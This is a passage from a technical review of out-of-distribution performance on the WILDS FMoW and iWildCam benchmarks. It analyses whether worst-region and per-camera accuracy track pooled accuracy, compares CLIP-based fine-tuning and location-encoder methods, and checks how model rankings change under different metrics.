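If the region diverges, model D is the best model overall and the worst one in the region. The pooled scores still form an almost straight rising line, with an R² above 0.99, while the region's scores lie close to a falling line. R² doesn't show whether a line rises or falls, so the slope matters too.

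If a region supplies a share s of the images, pooled accuracy keeps rising from one model to the next as long as

(1 − s) × gain elsewhere > s × loss in the region

The region's share is one ninth, so its accuracy would have to fall eight points for every point gained elsewhere before the pooled score stopped rising. A decline at a single camera is even easier to miss. A camera with 194 photos, the iWildCam median, would supply less than half a percent of the OOD test set, so if its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, pooled accuracy would drop by less than half a point.

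### Worst-region accuracy in FMoW

The best evidence about Africa comes from Miller and colleagues, who also plotted each model's worst-region accuracy against its pooled ID accuracy, for both the 2013–2016 validation images and the 2016–2018 test images. A rising line fit both plots with an R² of at least 0.98. The worst region was generally Africa, so across the whole collection of models, accuracy in Africa is lower than pooled accuracy but rises steadily with it.

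Across three kinds of model with varied settings, training times and amounts of training data, the fit was looser for worst-region accuracy (R² above 0.91) than for pooled accuracy (R² above 0.99). Some extra scatter is unavoidable, because Africa has far fewer test images than the whole set. The worst region may also differ between models, especially weak ones.

Miller and colleagues also plotted worst-region accuracy on both axes, and pretrained models and models trained from scratch again followed one trend. But for the standard model, the worst region is Europe or Asia on the earlier images and Africa on the later ones, so this plot doesn't compare accuracy in Africa across the two periods.

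We can also infer little about the other four regions from worst-region accuracy. Oceania has so few images that its accuracy could diverge from the pooled trend without visibly changing either plot. Divergence in a large region would be easier to notice. If a region with 30% of the images lost 2.3 points for every point gained elsewhere, the pooled trend would be flat.

### Differences among strong models

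As with the pooled line, the wide range of models in these plots raises R², but nobody choosing a model for real use is deciding between a random forest and a ResNet. The formula for R² makes it possible to estimate how well the line would fit strong models alone:

R² = explained variance / (explained variance + unexplained variance)

Suppose the worst-region accuracies of all the models have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale. Now keep only strong models, for which the line predicts worst-region accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.05, or just under two percentage points. If the models miss the line by as much as before, R² drops sharply:

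| R² over all models | Typical miss near 32% accuracy | R² among the strong models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.0 points | 0.44 |
| 0.91 | 4.3 points | 0.15 |

Accuracy in Africa could therefore follow the line closely over the full range even if the line is little help in predicting which of two good models is better there. Miller and colleagues did not publish a fit for strong FMoW models alone or separate fits for each region.

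A results table in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023) allows a rough check, since it gives both pooled and worst-region OOD accuracy for ten training methods, including ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The R² between the two scores is 0.68 across all ten methods, but it falls to 0.43 without Group DRO, which has by far the lowest pooled accuracy. Among the other nine, whose pooled accuracies range from 50.2% to 52.9%, worst-region accuracy still tends to rise with pooled accuracy, but only loosely.

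This check has no ID scores, so it tests only whether worst-region accuracy follows pooled accuracy on the same later images. Chance differences between training runs explain part of the scatter, since the standard deviation of worst-region accuracy over three runs is nearly two points for some methods. Several methods also use domain labels, which could keep them from falling on the same line as ordinary models.

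When Irie and colleagues reduced the batch size (the number of images a model processes before each update) from 64 to 20, worst-region accuracy on the FMoW test set rose from 31.4% to 34.4%. If worst-region and ID accuracy rise equally on the probit scale, a model with about 60% ID accuracy would have to raise its ID accuracy by three points to stay on the line. A smaller ID gain would mean the new batch size helped the worst region in particular.

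A region's trend may also be curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) plotted models' accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group under subpopulation shifts. The models formed a rising curve rather than a line, and the curve bent more when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation.

Africa is a minority group in FMoW's training images, so its trend could bend too. A straight line can fit well even when a trend bends. For points spread evenly along y = x² between 0 and 1, a straight line has an R² of 0.94, although the curve is almost flat at the start. An R² just above 0.91 therefore doesn't rule out a marked bend, while 0.98 allows much less bending.

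### Single cameras in iWildCam

Nobody appears to have published a plot of this kind for single iWildCam cameras. Miller and colleagues plotted macro F1 for all the test cameras together, and Baek and colleagues did the same with accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether accuracy at any one camera follows the pooled trend.

Different groups of cameras may rank models differently, though the evidence is slight. Irie and colleagues compared two iWildCam models, one selected by macro F1 and the other by accuracy. The model selected by accuracy did better on the validation cameras (66.6% to 64.1%) but slightly worse on the test cameras (68.6% to 69.0%). Irie and colleagues describe the correlation between validation and test performance as weak. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and some of the lead on the validation cameras was probably luck, because selecting a model for its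 high score tends to favor one that scored well by chance.

Accuracy at a single camera could plausibly diverge from the pooled trend because it depends on so few species. According to Irie and colleagues, three-quarters of the cameras have at most about ten of the 182 labels. A new model could improve on average by recognizing more birds, yet do worse at a camera that mostly photographs two similar antelope species.

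The camera labels and the public predictions of benchmark models would allow a direct test:

1. Calculate each model's accuracy at each test camera.
2. Plot it against the model's ID score on probit axes, with a separate line for each camera.
3. Repeat this with random samples of photo bursts from all the cameras, each sample as large as one camera's set, to see how much the slope varies by chance.
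4. Check any camera with a flat or falling line on models that played no part in finding it.

Many cameras would have too few photos for this test. If a strong and a weak model differ in correctness on a fifth of a camera's 194 photos, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is about six percentage points. Testing more models removes little of this error, because they are all tested on the same photos. If the test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would flag two or three of the 48 cameras. Scores of 0% and 100%, which are common at cameras with very few photos, also can't be plotted on the probit scale.

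The same approach would work for FMoW's regions, with far more images per region. One could also plot accuracy on later African images against accuracy on earlier ones, although the ID test set probably contains fewer than 500 African images.

### Images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues found reversals inside test sets whose overall trend is clearly positive, including the photos from one Terra Incognita camera. Their program, OODSelect, starts with a table of which models labeled which OOD images correctly. It gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

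corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − Σ_j s_j)²

Here corr is the correlation across models, from −1 to 1, with both accuracies on the probit scale. S is the desired number of images, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer than that. The search doesn't use information about where an image came from or what it shows.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose the program's settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The datasets did not include FMoW or iWildCam.

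| OOD test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset with an inverse trend | Correlation in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one hospital's collection | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
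| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| VLCS, everyday photos | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

In the chest X-ray data, the trend is inverse on more than three-quarters of the images, while in PACS the program found only a small subset with a weak reversal.

In Terra Incognita, the correlation rises steadily as the program has to include more photos, reaching nearly zero at 2,500 photos and 0.58 at 4,500. The reversal is also weaker when calculated from the models' ranks, which limits the influence of outliers. For the selected 1,000 photos, the ordinary correlation is −0.77 but the rank correlation is only −0.22 (standard error 0.18). At 1,500 photos, the rank correlation is −0.54, so outliers can't explain the whole pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations doesn't change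 their conclusions. That holds better for the chest X-rays than for the smaller Terra Incognita subsets.

### Selected images and real sites

A program that searches thousands of images for a subset with a low correlation can collect scattered errors into a set that corresponds to no place, season or species. A reversal in such a set wouldn't show that any region or camera departs from the pooled trend, because no real camera photographs only the animals that good models get wrong.

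Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the subsets are not arbitrary. The reversals persist, though more weakly, when the models used to find the subsets differ in architecture from those used to test them. Subsets of different sizes also share more images than arbitrary selections would, although the program selects each subset separately. Choosing the images that look least like the training data did not produce the same reversals.

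For the chest X-rays, the researchers could also check medical records. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the OOD images. The two sets also differ in their proportions by sex and race. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding is almost the same in both, so a change in the class mix doesn't explain the reversal.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully answer the objection. The difference between 61% and 68% seems too small to explain a change in correlation from 0.85 to −0.46. For Terra Incognita, the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected photos apart. The suggestions included frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers found that this method gave inconsistent results. Overlap between subsets shows that the program keeps finding the same photos, but not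 that the photos share a feature people would recognize.

The complete test sets support the objection. All the Terra Incognita test photos come from a single new camera, and that camera as a whole follows the usual trend. So do both hospitals in the tissue-slide data. A camera would depart from the trend only if photos like the selected ones made up a large share of its total. This could happen with a camera that takes most of its photos at night, since infrared photos were common in the selected set.

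The reversals may come from what models learn at the training cameras. The researchers tested models that match images with text and had no training on the dataset, and found a correlation of 0.84 on the selected Terra Incognita photos. They warn against concluding that these models resist spurious correlations, because both sets of photos may be new to such a model, or its original training data may have included both.

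### A reversal at a whole hospital

The inverse trends that Teney and colleagues found in the WILDS tissue slides didn't depend on selecting images. The whole OOD test set comes from one new hospital, which is a natural site, like a camera.

The researchers started with ten DenseNet-121 networks, each pretrained with a different random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, to produce 1,000 ordinary models. Among models built on the same pretrained network, OOD accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

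To cover a wider range, they trained 24 versions of the last layer together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among the resulting 24,000 models, some had higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than the ordinary ones. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

By contrast, Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations for the tissue slides across many architectures. But a team that has chosen one network and is deciding how long to train it is choosing among similar models, so a plot of very different models could mislead it.

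Inverse trends also appear outside the tissue slides. Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets with standard architectures and well-known training methods, and found them to varying degrees in four. One of the four was Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, as a camera's surroundings can be in iWildCam.

A simplified version of their theory shows how the size of a shift can turn lagging into divergence. Suppose a model predicts a number y, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, from a single unreliable cue:

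x = y + α × noise

The noise also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the familiar data α is 0.5, so the best prediction is 0.8 times the cue. The average squared error of this prediction is

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8² × α²

A model that ignores the cue always predicts 0 and has an error of 1.

| Data | α | Error without the cue | Error with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
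| New, small shift | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| New, large shift | 2 | 1 | 2.60 |

The model that uses the cue loses much of its advantage after a small shift but is still better, as in a lagging region, and it is much worse after a large shift, as in a diverging region. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models that also use reliable features, adding an unreliable feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data if the feature's noise changes enough.

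By this reasoning, a reversal is most likely in Africa, the FMoW region where accuracy falls furthest. The rising worst-region line is evidence against a reversal among the models that Miller and colleagues trained, but it is weaker evidence about models that rely on different features. Teney and colleagues point out that even quite different architectures can share the same biases, so a long list of networks may be less varied than it seems.

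In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues reversed the trend on an altered version of FMoW. The altered training data has 30 classes and an artificial link between region and label, which a model can use as a shortcut. They fine-tuned ResNets and a DenseNet on this data and used the original WILDS test images as OOD data. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated when some training labels were wrong and the models fit every label, including the wrong ones. When the models didn't fit all the labels, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels. The link between region and label did not reverse the trend by itself.

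The original FMoW has milder versions of both problems, since Africa's class mix differs from that of other regions and some labels are wrong. The pooled trend still rises. A reversal within one region would be most likely among models trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, so those models are the ones worth checking region by region.

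## Have newer pretrained models narrowed the gaps?

Scores on both benchmarks have risen a lot since 2021, mainly because researchers now start from CLIP, a much larger pretrained model than the ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 used in the original baselines. Most of these newer models still score about 20 points lower on FMoW's worst region than on all regions pooled. Only methods that target weak groups or geography have narrowed that gap much. In iWildCam, the gap between familiar and new cameras has shrunk from 16 points of macro F1 to about 14, and to 11.5 in the best model.

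### How researchers adapt CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers. As *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) explains, CLIP learns from captioned images on the web. Training makes each image's list similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. For a batch of images I and captions T, the loss is

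−Σ_i log( exp(f(I_i)·g(T_i)) / Σ_j exp(f(I_i)·g(T_j)) ) − Σ_i log( exp(f(I_i)·g(T_i)) / Σ_j exp(f(I_j)·g(T_i)) )

The first sum is small if the model picks out each image's caption from the batch, and the second is small if it picks out each caption's image.

Like BioCLIP 2, CLIP can classify photos zero-shot, but it does so badly on these datasets. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP, in *Finetune like you pretrain*. On iWildCam, its macro F1 was 8.7 on the ID test set and 11.0 on the OOD test set. On FMoW, its accuracy was 20.4% on ID images and 18.7% in the worst region on later images. The FMoW gap is small and the iWildCam gap is reversed, because a model that never trained on a dataset has no familiar cameras or years. A small gap is therefore useful only if the scores are also good.

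Ordinary fine-tuning discards the text encoder and adds a layer with one output per class. It then trains this layer and the image encoder on the labeled photos with the usual classification loss, so it is still ERM, but with better initial weights.

Model soups, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, introduced, combine many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. The researchers train each copy with different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and then average the copies' internal numbers:

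θ_soup = (1/|S|) × Σ_{i in S} θ_i

Here θ_i denotes the parameters of copy i, and S is the set of copies in the soup. The greedy version starts with the copy that does best on validation data, tries adding the others from best to worst, and keeps each one only if the average does at least as well with it. The finished soup takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging works because copies with the same starting point usually stay close enough together that the models between them are also good. A very high learning rate can push them too far apart. For the two WILDS datasets, Wortsman and colleagues made soups from the larger CLIP ViT-L.

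FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps both encoders and CLIP's original loss. Goyal and colleagues turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of an impala", and continue training as if the labeled photos were more captioned images from the web. On iWildCam, replacing this loss with the usual classification loss, while still training both encoders, lowered macro F1 by 2 points at familiar cameras and 0.6 at new ones. Freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3 points. Goyal and colleagues found no single change that accounted for the whole benefit, and they leave the reason open.

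*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to design the loss. The loss combines nine terms, including the classification loss, CLIP's loss and penalties for moving away from the pretrained model. For each WILDS dataset, the program tries 500 mixtures of these terms, training for ten steps with each, and scores the resulting models on 1,000 images from the OOD validation set. *AutoFT* then trains fully with the best mixture.

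The top FLYP and AutoFT results also use weight ensembling, which blends the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP:

θ = α × θ_fine-tuned + (1 − α) × θ_pretrained

Goyal and colleagues try ten values of α between 0 and 1 and keep the one with the best ID validation score.

### Familiar and new cameras

The table compares leading iWildCam entries with the 2021 baseline. Choi and colleagues list the later scores, most of which come from the official WILDS leaderboard. "Pasted backgrounds" is Gao and colleagues' method.

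| Method | Network | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | OOD as share of ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 baseline | ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 66% |
| Pasted backgrounds | ResNet-50 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 73% |
| ERM | PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 | 73% |
| ERM | CLIP ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 | 74% |
| Model soup | CLIP ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 | 75% |
| FLYP | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 | 77% |
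| AutoFT | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 | 82% |

AutoFT's macro F1 at new cameras is five points higher than the 2021 baseline's at its training cameras. Most of the progress, however, raised scores at familiar and new cameras by similar amounts. From PNASNet to FLYP, macro F1 rose by 7.1 points at familiar cameras and 7.5 at new ones, so the gap narrowed by only 0.4 points. A gap of about 14 points can also occur without CLIP, since PNASNet, an older convolutional network, has one of that size.

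Scores at new cameras rose by more than the general improvement accounts for. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 in the ordinary way, and it scored 48.1 at familiar cameras and 35.0 at new ones. The 2021 ResNet scored nearly the same at familiar cameras, 47.0, but only 31.0 at new ones. ImageNet pretraining had a similar effect in 2021, when it put models on a separate, higher line relating new-camera scores to familiar-camera scores. The choice of settings doesn't explain CLIP's advantage, because Goyal and colleagues used only ID validation data, while the 2021 baseline's settings were chosen with OOD validation data.

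A better training method can still widen the gap. On ViT-B/16 without weight ensembling, FLYP beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.1 points at familiar cameras but by only 0.6 at new ones, which is within the 1.2-point margin of error. The gap therefore grew from 13.1 to 16.6 points. Weight ensembling reduced it to 15.4.

AutoFT's smaller gap depends on labeled photos from new cameras. Choi and colleagues ran its search on the same network with two kinds of validation photos:

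| Photos used to choose the loss | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training cameras | 52.3 | 35.8 | 16.5 |
| From new validation cameras | 51.0 | 38.3 | 12.7 |

The photos from new cameras are used only to choose the loss, not to train the model. Using them lowers the score by 1.3 points at familiar cameras and raises it by 2.5 at the test cameras, which are separate from both the familiar cameras and the ones that supplied these photos. The OOD score rose only slightly with more photos, from 37.2 with 200 to 37.8 with 10,000. The loss that the program found for FMoW scored 35.5 at new cameras on iWildCam, only half a point above ordinary fine-tuning. The search therefore seems to find a loss suited to a particular kind of shift, and a team with a new dataset would have to repeat it.

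None of these scores shows whether the worst cameras improved along with the rest.

### Pooled and worst-region accuracy

Choi and colleagues label the first accuracy in their FMoW table as ID, but for the leaderboard entries it is almost certainly pooled accuracy on the later images. They give 51.2% for a DenseNet trained with Group DRO, which is close to the standard DenseNet's 53.0% on later images and far from its 59.7% on earlier ones. The table below therefore lists the leaderboard scores as pooled accuracy on later images. It omits AutoFT's 72.1%, which may be an ID accuracy like the other FMoW results for that method.

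| Method | Network | Pooled OOD accuracy | Worst-region OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 baseline | DenseNet-121 | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
| DFR | DenseNet-121 | 53.4% | 42.8% | 10.6 |
| ERM | CLIP ViT-L | 66.9% | 46.1% | 20.8 |
| Model soup | CLIP ViT-L | 69.5% | 47.6% | 21.9 |
| Freeze-Embed | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 68.3% | 50.3% | 18.0 |
| AutoFT | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | – | 51.8% | – |

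Going from the 2021 DenseNet to fine-tuned CLIP raised pooled accuracy by 13.9 points and worst-region accuracy by 13.8, so the gap between them barely changed. The gap also stayed the same on the probit scale, at about 0.535. This is consistent with the worst region lagging behind rather than diverging. The model soup improved pooled accuracy more than worst-region accuracy, which widened the gap slightly.

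Freeze-Embed, which fine-tunes every layer of the network except the first, has lower pooled accuracy than the soup, but its accuracy in its worst region is 2.7 points higher.

DFR (deep feature reweighting) is the outlier, halving the gap using the old DenseNet with no loss of pooled accuracy. It keeps a trained network and retrains only the last layer, normally on a small held-out set in which each group is equally common. The network's features must therefore already have contained much of the information needed to classify images from the worst region, but the original last layer was poorly fitted to use it. If the held-out images include later years, some of the gain may come from those images, as in the mixed-to-test comparison, where later training images alone raised the worst region's accuracy to 48.6%.

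That 48.6% is also slightly better than fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L managed without later images, although CLIP's pooled accuracy was almost ten points higher.

FLYP is not in the table because Goyal and colleagues report FMoW results only for ViT-B/16 and do not give pooled accuracy on later images. With that model, FLYP's worst-region accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. In-distribution accuracy was nearly identical (68.6% and 68.5%).

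### Telling the model where it is

The largest reduction in the regional gap among CLIP-era results comes from Crasto and Rolf, who give the model each image's coordinates. A location encoder turns latitude φ and longitude λ into a list of numbers that a network can use. The simpler of their two encoders, WRAP, starts from

[sin φ, cos φ, sin λ, cos λ]

and passes these four numbers through a small trainable network. The sines and cosines make places on either side of the 180° meridian come out as neighbors. The other encoder builds on GeoCLIP, a model already trained to match Flickr photos with the places where people took them.

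During training, the location encoder must also predict which region the coordinates belong to. The total loss is

loss = loss on the land-use label + 0.2 × loss on the region

After training, Crasto and Rolf discard the region predictor. The model needs coordinates for a new image but no region label.

They tried several ways to combine location and image. The best builds on D³G, the method from *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*. It trains a separate classifier h_j for each region j on top of shared image features, then blends their outputs according to the location:

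prediction = Σ_j β_j(location) × h_j(image features)

The weights β_j can vary within a region, so the prediction for a building in Morocco could combine the African and European classifiers. The table gives accuracy on the later FMoW images, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Pooled | Worst region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| Group DRO, with regions as groups | 65.0% | 50.0% | 15.0 |
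| D³G without a location encoder | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 |
| Geo Priors with GeoCLIP | 66.8% | 50.9% | 15.9 |
| D³G with WRAP | 66.9% | 53.1% | 13.8 |
| D³G with GeoCLIP | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |

The best version's worst-region accuracy is four points higher than AutoFT's and also exceeds the 2021 baseline's pooled accuracy. Its own pooled accuracy, however, fell by half a point. If the worst region is still Africa, which has about a ninth of the images, its 8.2-point gain alone would have raised pooled accuracy by nearly a point, so the other regions must have lost about 1.6 points on average.

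When Group DRO uses regions as groups, rather than years as it did in 2021, it gains only 2.4 points of accuracy in the worst region and loses 2.1 points of pooled accuracy.

Geo Priors, the row below D³G without a location encoder, multiplies the image model's score for each class by a second score for how likely that class is at the location. This could help if the main problem were that the model underestimates how common houses are in Africa. But Geo Priors learns those likelihoods from images taken before 2013, when houses made up a smaller share of the African images, so the likelihoods may be wrong. Blending regional classifiers also changes how the model interprets the image itself, which may be why it works better, though Crasto and Rolf don't test this explanation. The extra region-prediction loss doesn't reliably help either. With GeoCLIP features simply attached to the image features,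 worst-region accuracy was 52.8% without that loss and 52.0% with it.

### Pretraining on one continent at a time

If models do poorly in Africa because they have seen too few African images, pretraining on more of them should help. In *Pretrain Where?* (2026), Kaur, Purohit and colleagues tested a version of this idea with SatMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of satellite images and so needs no labels. They built seven pretraining sets of about 700,000 images each. Six each came from one continent, and the seventh drew equally on all six continents.

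The researchers then trained each model on fewer than 5,000 labeled FMoW images, spread equally over the continents. They trained only a final linear layer in one test and the whole network in another.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 66% |
| North America | 32% | 63% |
| South America | 27% | 62% |
| Asia | 27% | 60% |
| All six continents | 23% | 54% |
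| Oceania | 23% | 46% |
| Africa | 15% | 30% |
| None | 12% | 22% |

These scores are not comparable with those on the WILDS version of FMoW. Kaur and colleagues used images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which have far less detail, and kept only the 20 most frequent classes in each subset. They also did not train on earlier years and test on later ones.

The order stayed much the same when the researchers trained and tested on one continent at a time. European pretraining beat African pretraining even on African images, and pretraining on local images beat pretraining on European ones only in North America. After fine-tuning on the full FMoW set of about 700,000 images, the best and worst pretrained models were still more than ten points apart.

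Every model scored highest on the African subset and lowest on the European one. The standard WILDS model also did better in Africa than in Europe on images from the training years. Each subset has its own 20 classes, so the African task may have been easier. Still, the result is further evidence that African images aren't inherently hard to classify.

Kaur and colleagues looked for a property that good pretraining sets share, and found that their images tend to have more varied pixel values. They measure this variety by sorting the pixel values in each color or infrared band of an image into 100 bins and calculating the entropy −Σ_k p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of pixels in bin k. An image of a town surrounded by fields has higher entropy than one of bare sand. Average entropy was 1.61 for the African set and 2.46 for the European one. Across ten pretraining sets, performance had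 a correlation of 0.84 with average entropy and 0.42 with the balance between continents.

Ten sets is a small sample, and entropy may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of buildings in view. The experiment is evidence against adding African images indiscriminately. It provides less evidence about adding images of African towns, which an FMoW model has to recognize but which may be rare in a sample of the whole continent.

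### Errors that cluster on the map

A regional average can also hide patterns within a region. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBs*, propose a set of scores for this, which depend on where a model's errors fall rather than only on how many there are. One of them, the scale-grid score, works as follows:

1. Mark every test image on a map as right or wrong.
2. Draw a circle around a location and calculate p, the share of its n images that the model gets right.
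3. Divide the circle into equal squares, and calculate the same share p_k for the n_k images in each square.
4. Measure how far each square departs from the whole circle, and average over the squares.
5. Repeat for other circles and combine the results, giving more weight to circles with more images.

The departure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

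D_k = p × ln(p / p_k) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p_k))

circle's score = Σ_k (n_k / n) × D_k

Suppose a model gets 60% right in a circle containing two squares with the same number of examples. If it gets 60% right in each square, the score is 0. If it gets 90% right in one and 30% in the other, the score is 0.25, although accuracy across the circle is still 60%. Two other scores replace the squares with rings or pie slices to detect errors that depend on distance or direction. A fourth score, SSI, measures how unlikely the arrangement of right and wrong answers would be if they were shuffled at random.

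Wang and colleagues compared SatMAE with CROMA, another pretrained model for satellite images, after fine-tuning both. They report that CROMA is more accurate in almost all cases but also much more biased.

| Dataset | CROMA accuracy | SatMAE accuracy | CROMA grid score | SatMAE grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW with Sentinel-2 images | 52.7% | 64.8% | 61.47 | 2.16 |
| WorldStrat, first set of labels | 60.8% | 52.4% | 12.91 | 0.06 |
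| WorldStrat, second set of labels | 69.6% | 66.6% | 7.64 | 0.07 |
| EuroSAT | 97.4% | 74.3% | 0.25 | 0.03 |

On FMoW, by contrast, CROMA is both less accurate and more biased than SatMAE. SatMAE may have an advantage on this dataset because its original pretraining used FMoW images. On the other three datasets, the more accurate model has more clustered errors by all three scores (ring, slice and marked SSI). Wang and colleagues suspect that some network designs pick up hidden geographic patterns more readily than others, but don't test this.

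The size of the scores is hard to interpret because D_k grows without limit as p_k approaches 0, so a few squares where the model gets everything wrong can dominate the result.

For this test the circles have a radius of 0.01 radians, or about 64 kilometers, so the scores measure differences within a city and its surroundings, not between continents. A low score doesn't show that the gap between Africa and the rest of the world is small. A model that got 30% right everywhere in Africa and 55% right everywhere in Europe would score near zero. Wang and colleagues also chose circles large enough to hold at least 100 images, which favors places with many FMoW images.

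This may be why location encoders look less useful here than in Crasto and Rolf's results. On ordinary FMoW images, the best encoder with circles five times as wide raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.7%, while the grid score rose slightly, from 13.94 to 14.64.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model for text and images that OpenAI released in 2024. It labeled only 5.7% of the Sentinel-2 FMoW images correctly, compared with 1.6% for random guesses among 62 classes. Its grid score of 3.81 was far below CROMA's, but its accuracy was so low overall that it could not vary much from place to place. Much stronger general models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. Nobody appears to have published regional or per-camera scores for any of these newer models on either WILDS dataset.

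## Do macro F1 and worst-region accuracy change which model ranks first?

Among the methods that Koh and colleagues compared in 2021, the choice of score does not change which one ranks first. CORAL ranks first at new iWildCam cameras by both accuracy and macro F1, and ERM ranks first on later FMoW images by both pooled and worst-region accuracy. Several lower-ranked methods change places, but random differences between training runs could explain most of those changes. Some newer FMoW models do trade first place when the score changes, in one case by a wide margin.

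### Rankings on iWildCam

Koh and colleagues tried label reweighting on iWildCam, in addition to ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Label reweighting is ordinary training in which every label has the same total weight, however many photos it has. The table shows scores at the 48 new test cameras, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rank | Macro F1 | Rank |
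|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 73.3 (4.3) | 1 | 32.8 (0.1) | 1 |
| Group DRO | 72.7 (2.0) | 2 | 23.9 (2.1) | 4 |
| ERM | 71.6 (2.5) | 3 | 31.0 (1.3) | 2 |
| Label reweighting | 68.8 (1.6) | 4 | 26.2 (1.4) | 3 |
| IRM | 59.8 (3.7) | 5 | 15.1 (4.9) | 5 |

Group DRO moves the most, from second place by accuracy to fourth by macro F1. The spread between runs gives a rough test of such moves. If methods A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B over three runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

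√((s_A² + s_B²) / 3)

With so few runs, a difference needs to be about three times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Group DRO's accuracy is 1.1 points higher than ERM's, with a standard error of 1.8, so the two are effectively tied. Its macro F1 is 7.1 points lower, a difference five times its standard error. Group DRO therefore goes from a tie with ERM on accuracy to clearly behind it on macro F1.

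The swap between Group DRO and label reweighting is less certain. Group DRO is 3.9 points ahead in accuracy (2.6 standard errors) and 2.3 points behind in macro F1 (1.6 standard errors). The same swap occurs on the validation cameras and on both sets of photos from the training cameras, although one of the macro F1 differences is only 0.2 points. These results make it unlikely that the swap depends on which 48 cameras are in the test set, but they can't rule out luck in training, because all the scores come from the same trained models.

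CORAL's first place is also weak. Its leads over ERM, 1.7 points in accuracy and 1.8 in macro F1, are both less than three times their standard errors. ERM has higher accuracy and macro F1 in the other three sets of photos, so a team that chose its method on the validation cameras would have picked ERM.

The three CORAL runs have almost the same macro F1 at the test cameras, but their accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Runs that recognize the average species equally well can differ a lot in accuracy, for instance if one labels photos "empty" more readily. The close agreement in macro F1 is probably due to chance, because the spread in macro F1 on the ID test set is 3.5 points.

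IRM ranks last by both scores. Koh and colleagues suspect this is because the usual estimate of IRM's penalty can be too low when it comes from cameras with few photos.

The comparison may also favor ERM slightly, because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They then tuned only the penalty weight for CORAL and IRM, and kept a default step size for Group DRO.

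### Rankings on FMoW

| Method | Pooled accuracy (%) | Rank | Worst-region accuracy (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 (0.55) | 1 | 32.3 (1.25) | 1 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 (0.50) | 2 | 30.8 (0.81) | 3 |
| IRM | 50.8 (0.13) | 3 | 30.0 (1.37) | 4 |
| CORAL | 50.5 (0.36) | 4 | 31.7 (1.24) | 2 |

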